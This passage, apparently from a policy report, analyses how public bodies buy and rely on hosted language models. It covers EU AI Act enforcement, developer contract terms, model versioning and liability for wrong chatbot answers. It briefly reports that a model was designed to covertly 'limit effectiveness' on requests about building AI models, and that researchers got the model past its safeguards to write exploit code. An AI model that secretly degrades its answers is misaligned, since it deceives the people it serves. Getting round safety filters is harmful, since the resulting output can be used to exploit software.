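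In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies have a plausible defence, because the Act exempts research and both sets of incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly.

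The Commission's reported questions concern security, outside evaluation, monitoring, copyright and the summer's incidents, but not whether developers give usable documentation to those who build on their models. Of the developers' duties, that one would help a city most directly. The Commission may have asked about it without anyone reporting it, but so far there is no public sign that it has enforced the duty.

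### What documentation cannot tell a public body

The list in Annex XII doesn't mention how often a model guesses when a search finds nothing, or how often it refuses harmful requests in Polish, so a developer could give a city everything on the list without revealing either. The general duty to explain a model's limitations might cover such figures if the developer has them, but a developer that has never tested its model on Polish benefit rules has no results to share.

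The documents also describe the model at one point in time, without the public layer. *Governance-as-Code*, by Paul and Nandy (2026), illustrates the problem with a hypothetical chatbot that advises on credit. Three weeks after the chatbot's assessment, its operator rebuilds the document search with updated texts, and the share of answers containing invented claims rises from 4% to 9%. The weights haven't changed, so every statement in the developer's documents is still true. The change doesn't clearly count as a substantial modification, so nobody has to assess the system again.

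Paul and Nandy divide the work accordingly. The operator checks that the developer's summary of its training data exists, and documents only what it controls, such as fine-tuning data and the document collection. Their software takes a digital fingerprint of that collection and starts new tests within four hours if the fingerprint no longer matches the one from the assessment. In trials on two company systems, the automated checks found everything that a manual expert audit had found, with about 75% less work. That is encouraging for a city with few auditors, but automated checks can find only the faults that somebody has defined.

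A public body also has to take much of the documentation on trust. In an open letter to EU leaders described by Uuk, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for example about computing power and test results. A benefits office is even less able to check them than the AI Office, which can at least order access to the model.

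Even accurate documents rarely show why a model gave a particular answer. A summary of Llama 2's training data might have shown Taiwan's Academia Sinica how much text came from mainland China, but not whether that text or the academy's own fine-tuning made the model name Xi Jinping as the country's leader.

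## What can a contract shift, and who decides when the model changes?

Until the AI Act's high-risk rules apply in December 2027, a public body that wants a developer's help with a faulty answer usually has to negotiate for it. Developers start from their own standard terms, which make the customer responsible for the model's answers, limit the compensation it can claim, and let the developer change or withdraw the model.

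### Two developers' terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover organisations that use Claude through the company's own interface. European and British customers sign with its Irish company, under Irish law, and take disputes to a single arbitrator in Dublin. The customer must decide whether an answer is good enough for its purpose and whether a person should check it first. It must also tell its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. So a city that buys on these terms must display a warning much like GOV.UK Chat's, even if it would prefer to vouch for its answers.

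Neither Anthropic nor its customer normally owes the other more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a city pays €80,000 a year for the model, and a wrong answer about housing benefit costs 2,000 people €150 each. If the city compensates them, it pays €300,000 and can recover at most €80,000. To recover anything, it would have to show that Anthropic had broken the agreement or been negligent, which is hard when the company supplies the service "as is" and doesn't promise accurate answers. Anthropic also excludes indirect losses, and it could argue that the compensation paid to residents is an indirect loss. The cap is lowest just after a launch, when faults are most likely to surface, because the city has paid little by then (about €13,000 after two months).

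An indemnity, a promise to cover claims brought by a third party, can go beyond the cap. Anthropic's covers only intellectual property claims, such as a publisher suing the city over copied text. It doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's own data or from combining Claude with other content, as a chatbot does when it answers from retrieved documents. In return, the customer covers claims about data that it or its users enter, and about uses that break Anthropic's usage policy.

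Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard agreement, the customer also covers any claim related to applications it builds on OpenAI's models. If a resident sued OpenAI over a wrong answer from a city's chatbot, OpenAI could make the city pay. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in company terms. Its summary, *OpenAI Business Terms*, still lists the 12-month cap and compulsory arbitration, and adds that the customer alone is responsible for complying with trade and sanctions law.

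The US government buys on different terms. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, approved OpenAI's federal agreement on 30 April 2026. Anthropic's agreement dates from 2025 or earlier and covers sales through the reseller Carahsoft.

| Term | Anthropic, standard | Anthropic, US federal | OpenAI, standard (May 2025) | OpenAI, US federal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
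| Who answers for outputs | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Cap on liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees from the reseller | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | 12 months' fees, with more exceptions |
| Developer covers claims about | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Customer covers claims about | Its data; banned uses | Nothing, if a federal agency | Its data; its applications; breaches | Nothing |
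| Reasons for suspension | Security, breach, legal ban, higher costs, loss of a vendor | Security, breach, unpaid reseller | Security, breach, legal duty, late payment | Security, legal duty |
| Audit | None in the main terms | None in the main terms | Copy of a security audit once a year | Copy of a security audit once a year |
| Withdrawal or change of service | 30 days' notice to end the agreement | Six months' transition if a country loses support | Right to leave if an update seriously reduces functions | Same right, plus a refund if a service ends |
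| Disputes | Arbitration in Dublin for Europe | Federal procedure | Arbitration | Federal procedure |

None of the four agreements specifies how long a particular model version must stay available. Under the audit right, OpenAI gives the customer a report on its security, written by an auditor OpenAI has hired. The customer can't use this right to inspect how the model handles benefit questions.

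### What a very large buyer can get

Much of the difference between the standard and federal columns comes from statute. The Anti-Deficiency Act stops American officials from promising money that Congress hasn't provided, so an agency can't agree to cover a company's claims without limit. The federal disputes procedure requires both developers to keep supplying the service during a contract dispute. Another country could write similar rules into its procurement law, and its small towns could then rely on them without negotiating.

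Anthropic also agreed with its federal customers that a new usage policy generally can't take effect in the middle of an order, and that the overall security of the service may not materially decline. The company warrants that it developed the model to operate in line with its model card, the published description of the model and its tests. This warranty covers what Anthropic designed and intended the model to do, so an agency could struggle to prove a breach with a list of wrong answers.

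Both federal agreements left the customer responsible for outputs. A European city acting alone is unlikely to shift that responsibility if the American government didn't.

Buying through a reseller adds a risk. If Carahsoft stops paying Anthropic, Anthropic may cut off the agency, even if the agency has paid Carahsoft in full. Anthropic also doesn't have to take the agency on as a direct customer. AWS makes its Bedrock customers responsible for inputs and outputs. A public body that buys through a reseller therefore needs to know which promises the reseller makes itself and which it only passes on.

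### Why the duties stay with the public body

A contract binds the parties who sign it. The supplier can promise to reimburse a city, but a regulator can still pursue the city, and a resident who relied on the service's answer never agreed to the supplier's cap on liability.

The AI Act assigns duties according to what each party does. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a checklist for a recruiting tool built on another company's model. They conclude that whoever provides the finished system must ensure that it complies, even if the model's developer holds the necessary technical information. A contract can make the developer supply evidence or pay for a missed duty, but the duty itself stays with the provider, except when someone rebrands a high-risk system.

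Usage policies shift costs less visibly. OpenAI's policy forbids tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), one lawyer said the company's October 2025 rewording of this rule aimed to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible, and another doubted that this would be enough as a defence. A city's public chatbot that tells a tenant whether to withhold rent might break such a policy where only lawyers may give that advice. The city could then face suspension by OpenAI and a demand to cover the company's costs, as well as the tenant's complaint.

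### Clauses written for public buyers

In March 2025 a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for buying AI. The clauses are voluntary, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They turn many of the AI Act's requirements into promises by the supplier, including on risk management, documentation, logs, human oversight and cooperation with audits.

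The clauses deliberately leave liability, payment and governing law to the rest of the contract, so a city could include all of them and still recover no more than a year's fees. The clauses also suit the vendor of a finished system better than the developer of a bare model. A vendor that accepts them takes on duties it can't always meet without the developer, whose own terms may not promise the same. No large developer appears to have publicly accepted the clauses for a hosted model, although confidential contracts may contain something similar.

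American federal rules focus more on the buyer's independence. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to avoid depending on one vendor and to prevent vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. The memorandum also covers notice before a vendor adds new AI features. A July 2025 executive order requires contracts for large language models to include terms on ideological neutrality. If an agency ends such a contract because the vendor broke it and didn't fix the problem, the vendor must pay to decommission the model.

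OpenAI's federal agreement matches the rule on training data. It provides for less notice than the rule does, because the company has to warn customers only about updates that materially reduce what the service can do. An update that makes a chatbot give longer answers or guess more often might not require a warning. The neutrality rule poses a different problem for a public information service, because an agency could use it to press for answers that suit the government in power.

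A public body that can't negotiate much would probably benefit most from adding a few modest terms to the contract: dated model names, notice of filter changes as well as retirements, a period in which the old and new models both run, and records of which model produced each answer. The developer can provide all of these without accepting responsibility for what a city's chatbot tells people.

### A model can change without changing its name

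Notice of retirements isn't enough, because the same model can behave differently under different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 is an example. Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026 with filters that automatically passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some of the safeguards lifted.

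Customers could see only some of the limits. Anthropic had disclosed in its system card, a long technical report, that the model would detect requests about developing advanced language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted by Willison in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). From that week, Anthropic visibly redirected flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and sent customers' software a reason, according to Fortune (2026).

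Few people ask a benefits chatbot how to build a language model. But most attempts to trace a bad answer to a hidden limit of this kind would fail, because the logs would show the right model and documents but not the reason for the poor reply.

Visible filters can also affect harmless questions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its filters to catch some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the end of June it added a filter that flags harmless requests even more often during routine coding. A farmer's question about storing pesticides or a council programmer's request for help with a bug might conceivably go to the weaker model.

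An average score can hide this. Suppose Fable 5 answers 92% of a service's questions correctly, the weaker model answers 80% correctly, and filters reroute 2% of questions to the weaker model. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.24 percentage points (2% × 12), but people who ask about the affected subjects get wrong answers two and a half times as often (20% instead of 8%).

### Pinning a version and testing the next one

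Developers often offer a model under a dated name, which refers to one fixed version, and a general name, which refers to the latest. Using the dated name, called pinning, protects a service from unannounced changes to the model's weights, so the public body can finish testing a new version before moving to it. The developer's filters can still change, and pinning lasts only until the host retires the version, as Amazon did with Claude Sonnet 4.

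A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. The team keeps a set of real or realistic questions with agreed answers, runs them through the complete service with the old and new models, and compares the results question by question. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the old model gets 900 right and the new one 910. The new model fixes 50 old errors and makes 40 new ones. A simple check of whether the difference could be chance is

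z = (50 − 40) ÷ √(50 + 40) ≈ 1.05.

A value below about 2 could easily arise by chance, so the team can't conclude that the new model is better. But it can read the 40 new errors. If 25 of them concern disability benefits, the team has a good reason to wait, whatever the total. Running the old model twice also helps, because some answers will differ between runs of the same model.

The questions should include awkward ones that might trigger a filter, and the log should record which model replied. The developer can change a filter at any time, so the team has to repeat a smaller test regularly, even if it hasn't changed anything itself.

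### When a new model makes a new system

For a high-risk service, replacing the model may also count as a substantial modification, for instance if it affects compliance with the AI Act. The Act requires accuracy, so a new model that gets more claims wrong could clearly affect compliance. A model that is more accurate overall might too, if it gives worse results for one group of claimants.

Schnurr suggests borrowing from neighbouring fields. Official guidance on medical devices has examples of significant and minor software changes and a flowchart for telling them apart. Under the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, the question is whether an update creates risks that the original assessment didn't anticipate or increases those it did. Applied to a benefits tool, that criterion would catch a replacement model that guesses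 more often when the search finds nothing, even if its average accuracy stayed the same. A regression test would show whether it does.

Responsibility for a model change also depends on who provides the system. If a vendor sells a finished eligibility checker and installs a new model in it, the vendor has changed its own product and has to reassess it where necessary. A benefits office that built its own tool on a hosted model is the provider, so the change is legally the office's, even if the developer forced it by retiring the old version. In that case, the developer chooses the retirement date, and the office has to complete the assessment before then.

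The office can prepare by describing future model replacements in its first assessment, with limits that any new model must meet. It is uncertain whether this would work. The Act's definition excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned, but its specific rule on planned changes concerns systems that keep learning, and an authority might doubt that anyone can foresee the risks of a model that doesn't exist yet. The office also needs time to find, test and assess a replacement, and Anthropic can end its standard agreement with only 30 days' notice.

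### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to stop every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees and didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

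*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the US government feared hostile actors could get around the safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate. Researchers from the US Commerce Department's AI centre later tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong.

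Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms the next day. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers of cloud resellers had to wait longer, and mentions complaints that the model behaved differently afterwards. Anthropic was still talking to the government about when foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

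No public service is known to have failed because of the order. Few could have moved to a three-day-old model, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Sonnet 4, the model listed for GOV.UK Chat, was unaffected in June but was gone by the middle of October. Using an older model makes a service less exposed to a sudden government order, but the service has to replace that model sooner.

Because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, American customers lost access too. This helped foreign customers in one respect, since Americans had the same interest in a quick solution. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If such checks become common, a similar order could cut off almost every user of a Portuguese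 government chatbot and leave an American one running.

A contract offers little protection when the law forces a developer to stop providing a model. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service without liability if the law forbids it to continue, and end the agreement immediately. Even the six-month transition for federal customers applies only as far as the law allows. OpenAI can also suspend federal customers when the law requires it. A public body can at least arrange a fallback in advance, with prompts and regression tests ready for a second model. In June an older Claude model would have been enough. If an order covered everything Anthropic makes, the fallback would have to come from another developer, and if it covered American models generally, the fallback would have to be non-American or self-hosted.

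Companies can also withdraw services by choice. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. This is a rare public case of an American supplier withdrawing services from part of a foreign government for breaking its terms. Microsoft had a specific and serious reason, but it made the decision itself, and a developer could use similar terms against a welfare office whose fraud checks it regarded as surveillance.

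### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government has itself objected to depending on a supplier's rules. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded the company from government contracts. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that the government relied on one law about defence supply chains and another about federal information technology. Anthropic went to court on 9 March.

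According to Grogan, the government held that private companies shouldn't control AI for national security through their usage policies. In court it also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic challenged the designations, and in August a federal court in California found that one of them was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood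 in mid-November.

The designation restricts what the American government buys, so it doesn't stop a Danish ministry from using Claude. But the security argument applies to any government that uses a hosted model, because the developer can change the filters, replace the version or close the account. A foreign government has more reason to worry than the Pentagon, since the developer's home government can give orders too. It also has fewer ways to respond, because the Pentagon could exclude the company from federal contracts, while a small country's decision to stop buying would hardly matter to a company of Anthropic's size.

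The dispute also shows that a developer may enforce its usage policy against its own government even when it loses a lot by doing so. That is only limited reassurance for foreign buyers, because the surveillance limit Anthropic asked for protected Americans.

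## From whom can a person harmed by a wrong answer claim?

A resident misled by a city's chatbot has no contract with the company that made the model and, unlike the Pentagon, can't exclude a supplier from government contracts. Suppose she asks when she must apply for a family benefit worth €200 a month for a year. The chatbot answers 31 October, but the deadline is 30 September. She applies on 12 October, the city rejects her application, and she loses €2,400.

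Now suppose that, after a flood, the same chatbot wrongly tells a man that the order to boil tap water has ended. He drinks the water, spends a week in hospital and loses €2,400 in wages. In these two invented cases, the man and the woman lose the same amount of money, but he can claim it from more parties than she can.

### Penalties are separate from compensation

Any fine under the AI Act goes into public funds, not to the person harmed. The woman can complain under Article 85 to the authority that supervises the chatbot, but the Act gives her no right to compensation.

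A person harmed by a wrong answer may have a good claim even if nobody has broken the EU AI Act, because the Act's rules for simple information chatbots don't require correct answers. The European Commission could also fine a developer for failing to publish a summary of its training data, even if no resident has lost money. A breach can still help someone who sues, since a court may treat it as evidence of fault.

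### Getting the decision changed

The woman's simplest remedy is to get the benefit after all. She then doesn't need to know whether the model, the search or an old web page caused the mistake.

Under German social law, she could bring a restoration claim (*sozialrechtlicher Herstellungsanspruch*), which the social courts developed for people whom a benefits authority has advised wrongly. The authority must put them in the position they would have been in with correct advice, if its breach of duty caused the disadvantage and it can repair the damage by a lawful decision. The claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. The office would treat her October application as if it had arrived in September and pay her the €2,400.

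She would have to show that she would otherwise have applied in time, and that the chatbot's answer counts as the authority's advice. The second point is new, but she has a good argument, because the authority put the chatbot online under its own name to answer such questions. The remedy generally doesn't extend beyond social law, so it wouldn't help someone who missed a tax deadline.

British law gives claimants less protection. The courts sometimes hold a public body to what it told someone, but they require a clear statement without relevant qualifications, and they rarely make a body do something it has no legal power to do. A chatbot's warning to check every answer might count as a qualification, and an office usually can't extend a statutory deadline. A 1987 regulation lets the benefits department accept some late claims if one of its officers led the claimant to believe that a claim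 would fail.

The United States has a similar exception. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security employee wrongly told a woman she wasn't eligible for a benefit, so she applied about a year late. The Supreme Court refused her the missing payments. Congress later changed the law so that people who fail to apply for certain Social Security benefits because of misinformation from an officer or employee count as having applied earlier. The British and American rules both refer to human staff, so someone misled by a chatbot would have to persuade the authority or a court that the rule covers software.

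If the rejection stands, the city keeps €2,400 that it would have paid if its own chatbot had given the right date. That is a strong reason to change the decision, at least for people who met every condition except the deadline. The reason is weaker when a chatbot promises a benefit to someone who was never entitled to it. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a government employee gave a retired Navy welder an outdated rule on how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The welder lost $3,993, and the US Supreme Court held that no one could order a payment from the Treasury that Congress had not authorised.

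### Suing the public body

If the decision can't be changed, the woman can try to claim damages. In Germany, Article 34 of the constitution and section 839 of the Civil Code make the state liable when someone exercising a public office negligently breaches a duty owed to her. The courts require official information to be correct, clear and complete. The state's liability also covers losses that are purely financial.

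She must still prove negligence, and since no official wrote the answer, she would have to find it in how the city chose, tested or supervised the chatbot, for example if the city had seen wrong deadlines in its logs and done nothing. The city could reply that any language model makes unpredictable mistakes. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) answer a similar argument about AI agents in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Drawing mainly on Australian and English cases, they point out that a defendant has to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. A city that warns of wrong answers on its start page can hardly claim that it didn't foresee one. But foreseeing a risk isn't negligent in itself, and a city that tested carefully has a reasonable defence.

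German law adds two conditions. She loses the claim if she carelessly failed to appeal against the rejection. If the official was merely negligent, the state pays only if she can't get compensation from someone else, and for a lost benefit she usually can't. The man in hospital may have a claim against the developer, so the city could tell him to try there first. But the courts have narrowed this rule in some areas, such as road accidents.

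English courts have allowed claims for careless advice since *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), if the adviser took responsibility for the advice and the other person reasonably relied on it. Public bodies can also be liable. In *Welton v. North Cornwall District Council* (1997), a council had to compensate the owners of a guest house after an inspector demanded unnecessary building work. But the courts are reluctant to allow such claims over benefits, where Parliament has provided a system of appeals. The woman would probably do better to complain to the ombudsman or ask for one of the discretionary payments that the benefits department makes for maladministration.

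The US federal government has the strongest protection of the three. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue it for the negligence of its employees, but excludes claims arising from misrepresentation. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Neustadt* (1961) that this exclusion covers careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones. The Act also excludes the negligence of contractors. An American who loses a benefit because of a wrong date on America.gov therefore has almost no chance of winning damages from the federal government.

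The injured man has a better chance. Under German state liability law, he can claim for medical costs, lost wages, and pain and suffering. In England, he doesn't face the special limits on claims for purely financial loss. Even in the United States, the Supreme Court has linked the misrepresentation exception largely to financial and commercial interests, which leaves some room for an injury claim. However, a separate exception for discretionary decisions could still protect the government's decisions to offer the chatbot and how to test it.

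### Can the chatbot be someone else?

A public body might argue that the chatbot, not the body itself, gave the answer. Air Canada tried this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its real policy didn't allow applications after the journey.

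Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024), written for an email list of private-law scholars, singled out this passage. The tribunal ruled that the chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website", so the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told customers.

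The tribunal applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation, which Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* sets out. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement. He relied on it and lost money as a result. He received C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 in total with interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the airline's duty of care arose from its relationship with a paying customer. A resident who asks a city about a benefit is not a customer, and the city may have immunity. The New York commissioner who thought governments were safe from such a case was therefore partly right. New York's courts generally require someone who sues a city over a governmental function to show that the city owed a duty to them in particular, beyond its duty to the public.

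But the reasoning about separate entities should still apply to governments. Software has no assets and can't be sued, wherever it runs. Pointing out that an outside company made the model doesn't help a city either. The city might have a claim against its supplier, but it still chose to present the answers as its own.

### Do disclaimers work?

Air Canada's chatbot had linked to the page with the correct rule, much as GOV.UK Chat links to its sources. According to Business Law Today, the airline cited this link when it refused the refund, and argued to the tribunal that the correct information was available elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another.

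That is encouraging for the woman who missed her deadline, but it doesn't settle what would happen if the chatbot had told her to check the date. The airline also referred to its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. *Moffatt* therefore shows little about whether a clear and prominent disclaimer would defeat a claim.

In England, a disclaimer can defeat a claim for careless advice, as it did in *Hedley Byrne* itself. But under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which treats the activities of public authorities as a business, a notice that limits liability to consumers isn't binding if it is unfair. Nobody can exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence, and the GOV.UK app's terms do not, though they do exclude liability for lost benefits. A court would have to decide whether it is fair for a government to invite people to use a chatbot instead of reading its guidance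 and then disclaim liability for its answers.

German authorities can't remove their official liability by publishing terms of use without a basis in statute. A warning can still reduce the woman's claim if she ignored obvious signs that the date was wrong. Her claim would be weaker if the answer linked directly to a short page with the correct deadline than if she had to search a 40-page leaflet for it.

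### The developer and purely financial loss

The woman might prefer to sue the developer, which is much richer than the city, but general liability law offers her little help. The main German provision on civil wrongs, section 823 of the Civil Code, protects life, health, property and similar rights, but not a person's wealth as such. English law usually requires the developer to have taken responsibility towards her, and a company that tells its customers to check every answer has declined that responsibility.

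EU product liability law doesn't help her either. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), manufacturers must pay for damage caused by defective products even if they were not at fault. It expressly includes software, whether people install it or use it over the internet, but Article 6 covers only three kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised damage to mental health
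- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work

The recitals, which explain the law, add that purely economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't by themselves create liability. A lost benefit is a purely economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that companies that sell AI agents under their own brand will likewise be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

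The injured man can claim his €2,400, because the directive covers financial losses that result from an injury, including wages. The woman could claim only if losing the benefit had caused a medically certified condition that affects her general health, so distress about money wouldn't be enough.

This limit exists because a wrong sentence can cause financial loss to thousands of people at once, and a manufacturer liable for all of it without being at fault might face unlimited claims. But financial loss is also the most likely harm from a chatbot about benefits and taxes, so the directive does not cover most of the cases relevant here.

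### When the new product rules apply

Member states must apply the new rules from 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and it covers apps, cloud services and AI systems, according to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria is late. The justice ministry's draft reached parliament only on 23 October, and the government had still not presented a bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

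An Austrian victim would still have legal options. Courts must interpret existing law in line with a directive as far as they can, and a person can rely on its precise provisions against a public body, though not against a private developer. Since *Francovich* (1991), people have also been able to claim compensation from a state that has failed to turn a directive into national law on time.

The new directive covers only products that reach the market or go into service after it takes effect. A chatbot that has been online since 2025 remains under the 1985 directive, which didn't mention software. But the new directive treats a product as new once a software update substantially modifies it. A city that replaces its chatbot's base model in 2027 may therefore bring the whole service under the stricter rules.

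### Who is the manufacturer?

The directive treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The term also covers anyone who has a product made or puts their own name on it. On that basis, a city that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own name is a manufacturer.

The directive covers only products supplied or used in the course of a commercial activity, so the city might object that it isn't a business. But recital 26 includes products made for a publicly funded service. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken this approach in *Veedfald* (2001), where a publicly funded Danish hospital had made a defective fluid that ruined a kidney before a transplant. Neither the case nor the recital concerned free information from a public authority, so the city could still contest the point.

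The base model is probably a component of the chatbot. If a defect in the model made the chatbot defective, the developer is liable as well as the city, and the injured man can claim the full amount from either. If the developer is outside the EU, the injured man can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. The directive's definition of a representative seems broad enough to include the one that the AI Act requires foreign developers to appoint, so he may have someone to sue in Europe even if the developer has no office there. A cloud reseller or the developer's European subsidiary might count as the importer, although that term fits physical goods better than a model on a server.

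Someone who substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's consent, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer too. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's purpose, performance or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also increases or changes the danger. The one-third compute test doesn't decide this, so a short fine-tuning run that removed many of a model's refusals might count as a substantial change.

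### Is a wrong answer a defective product?

The hardest question for the injured man is whether a product harmed him. Under Recital 13, information is not a product, so the rules don't apply to the content of digital files. In the *Krone* case (2021), an Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

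A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is the same kind of advice. But the chatbot's software produces the answer, whereas a newspaper only carries what a person wrote. The same recital states that software can cause damage "through its execution". Courts have not yet decided which comparison is better, and the result may depend on what went wrong.

Suppose the chatbot found a page from an earlier flood and accurately repeated its statement that people no longer had to boil their water. One could call this a fault in the information, because the software did what it was built to do. The man could reply that a safe search would have checked the date. He would have a stronger case if the search had found nothing and the model had made up the answer, because there would be no wrong information to pass on.

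### How the layers affect the defences

Even if the chatbot is defective, each manufacturer can try to show that the fault lies elsewhere. A component maker isn't liable if it proves that the defect comes from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The developer would therefore blame the city's system prompt, its document search or the lack of a filter for safety questions.

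The city has no matching defence if it was the one that built the model into the chatbot, because a manufacturer is also liable for defective components that it integrates. A city that has substantially modified somebody else's product can avoid liability if it proves that the damage relates to a part it didn't change. It might be able to prove this if it added a separate document search, but it would struggle if it fine-tuned the model, since training on tax questions can change how a model answers questions about water.

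Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. But they can't rely on this if the defect comes from software or updates under their control. So a developer that installs a worse filter a year after launch can't defend itself by showing that the model was safe at first. It also couldn't easily argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, since developers warn of wrong answers in their terms of use.

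A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by giving a warning, because under the directive a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. No contract or national law may limit what the injured person can claim. A court can reduce or refuse the man's compensation if he carelessly ignored a warning, but mistakes by third parties don't reduce it.

### How an injured person can prove it

The man has to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them. Once he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and, if proportionate, to present it in a form he can understand. For a chatbot, the evidence could include the stored answer, the passages the search returned and the results of earlier tests.

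The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the man only has to show that a defect, or its link with his injury, is likely. He doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

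The directive's disclosure rules apply to defendants, and it leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the man sues only the city, he gets the city's logs but not necessarily the developer's test results, so he has good reason to sue both. He has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom he could sue. In general, the right to claim ends ten years after the product reached the market.

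### The rules that the EU withdrew

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. National law would have determined which kinds of loss could be compensated, so the directive could have helped people who had lost only money. If the defendant had broken certain duties of care, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

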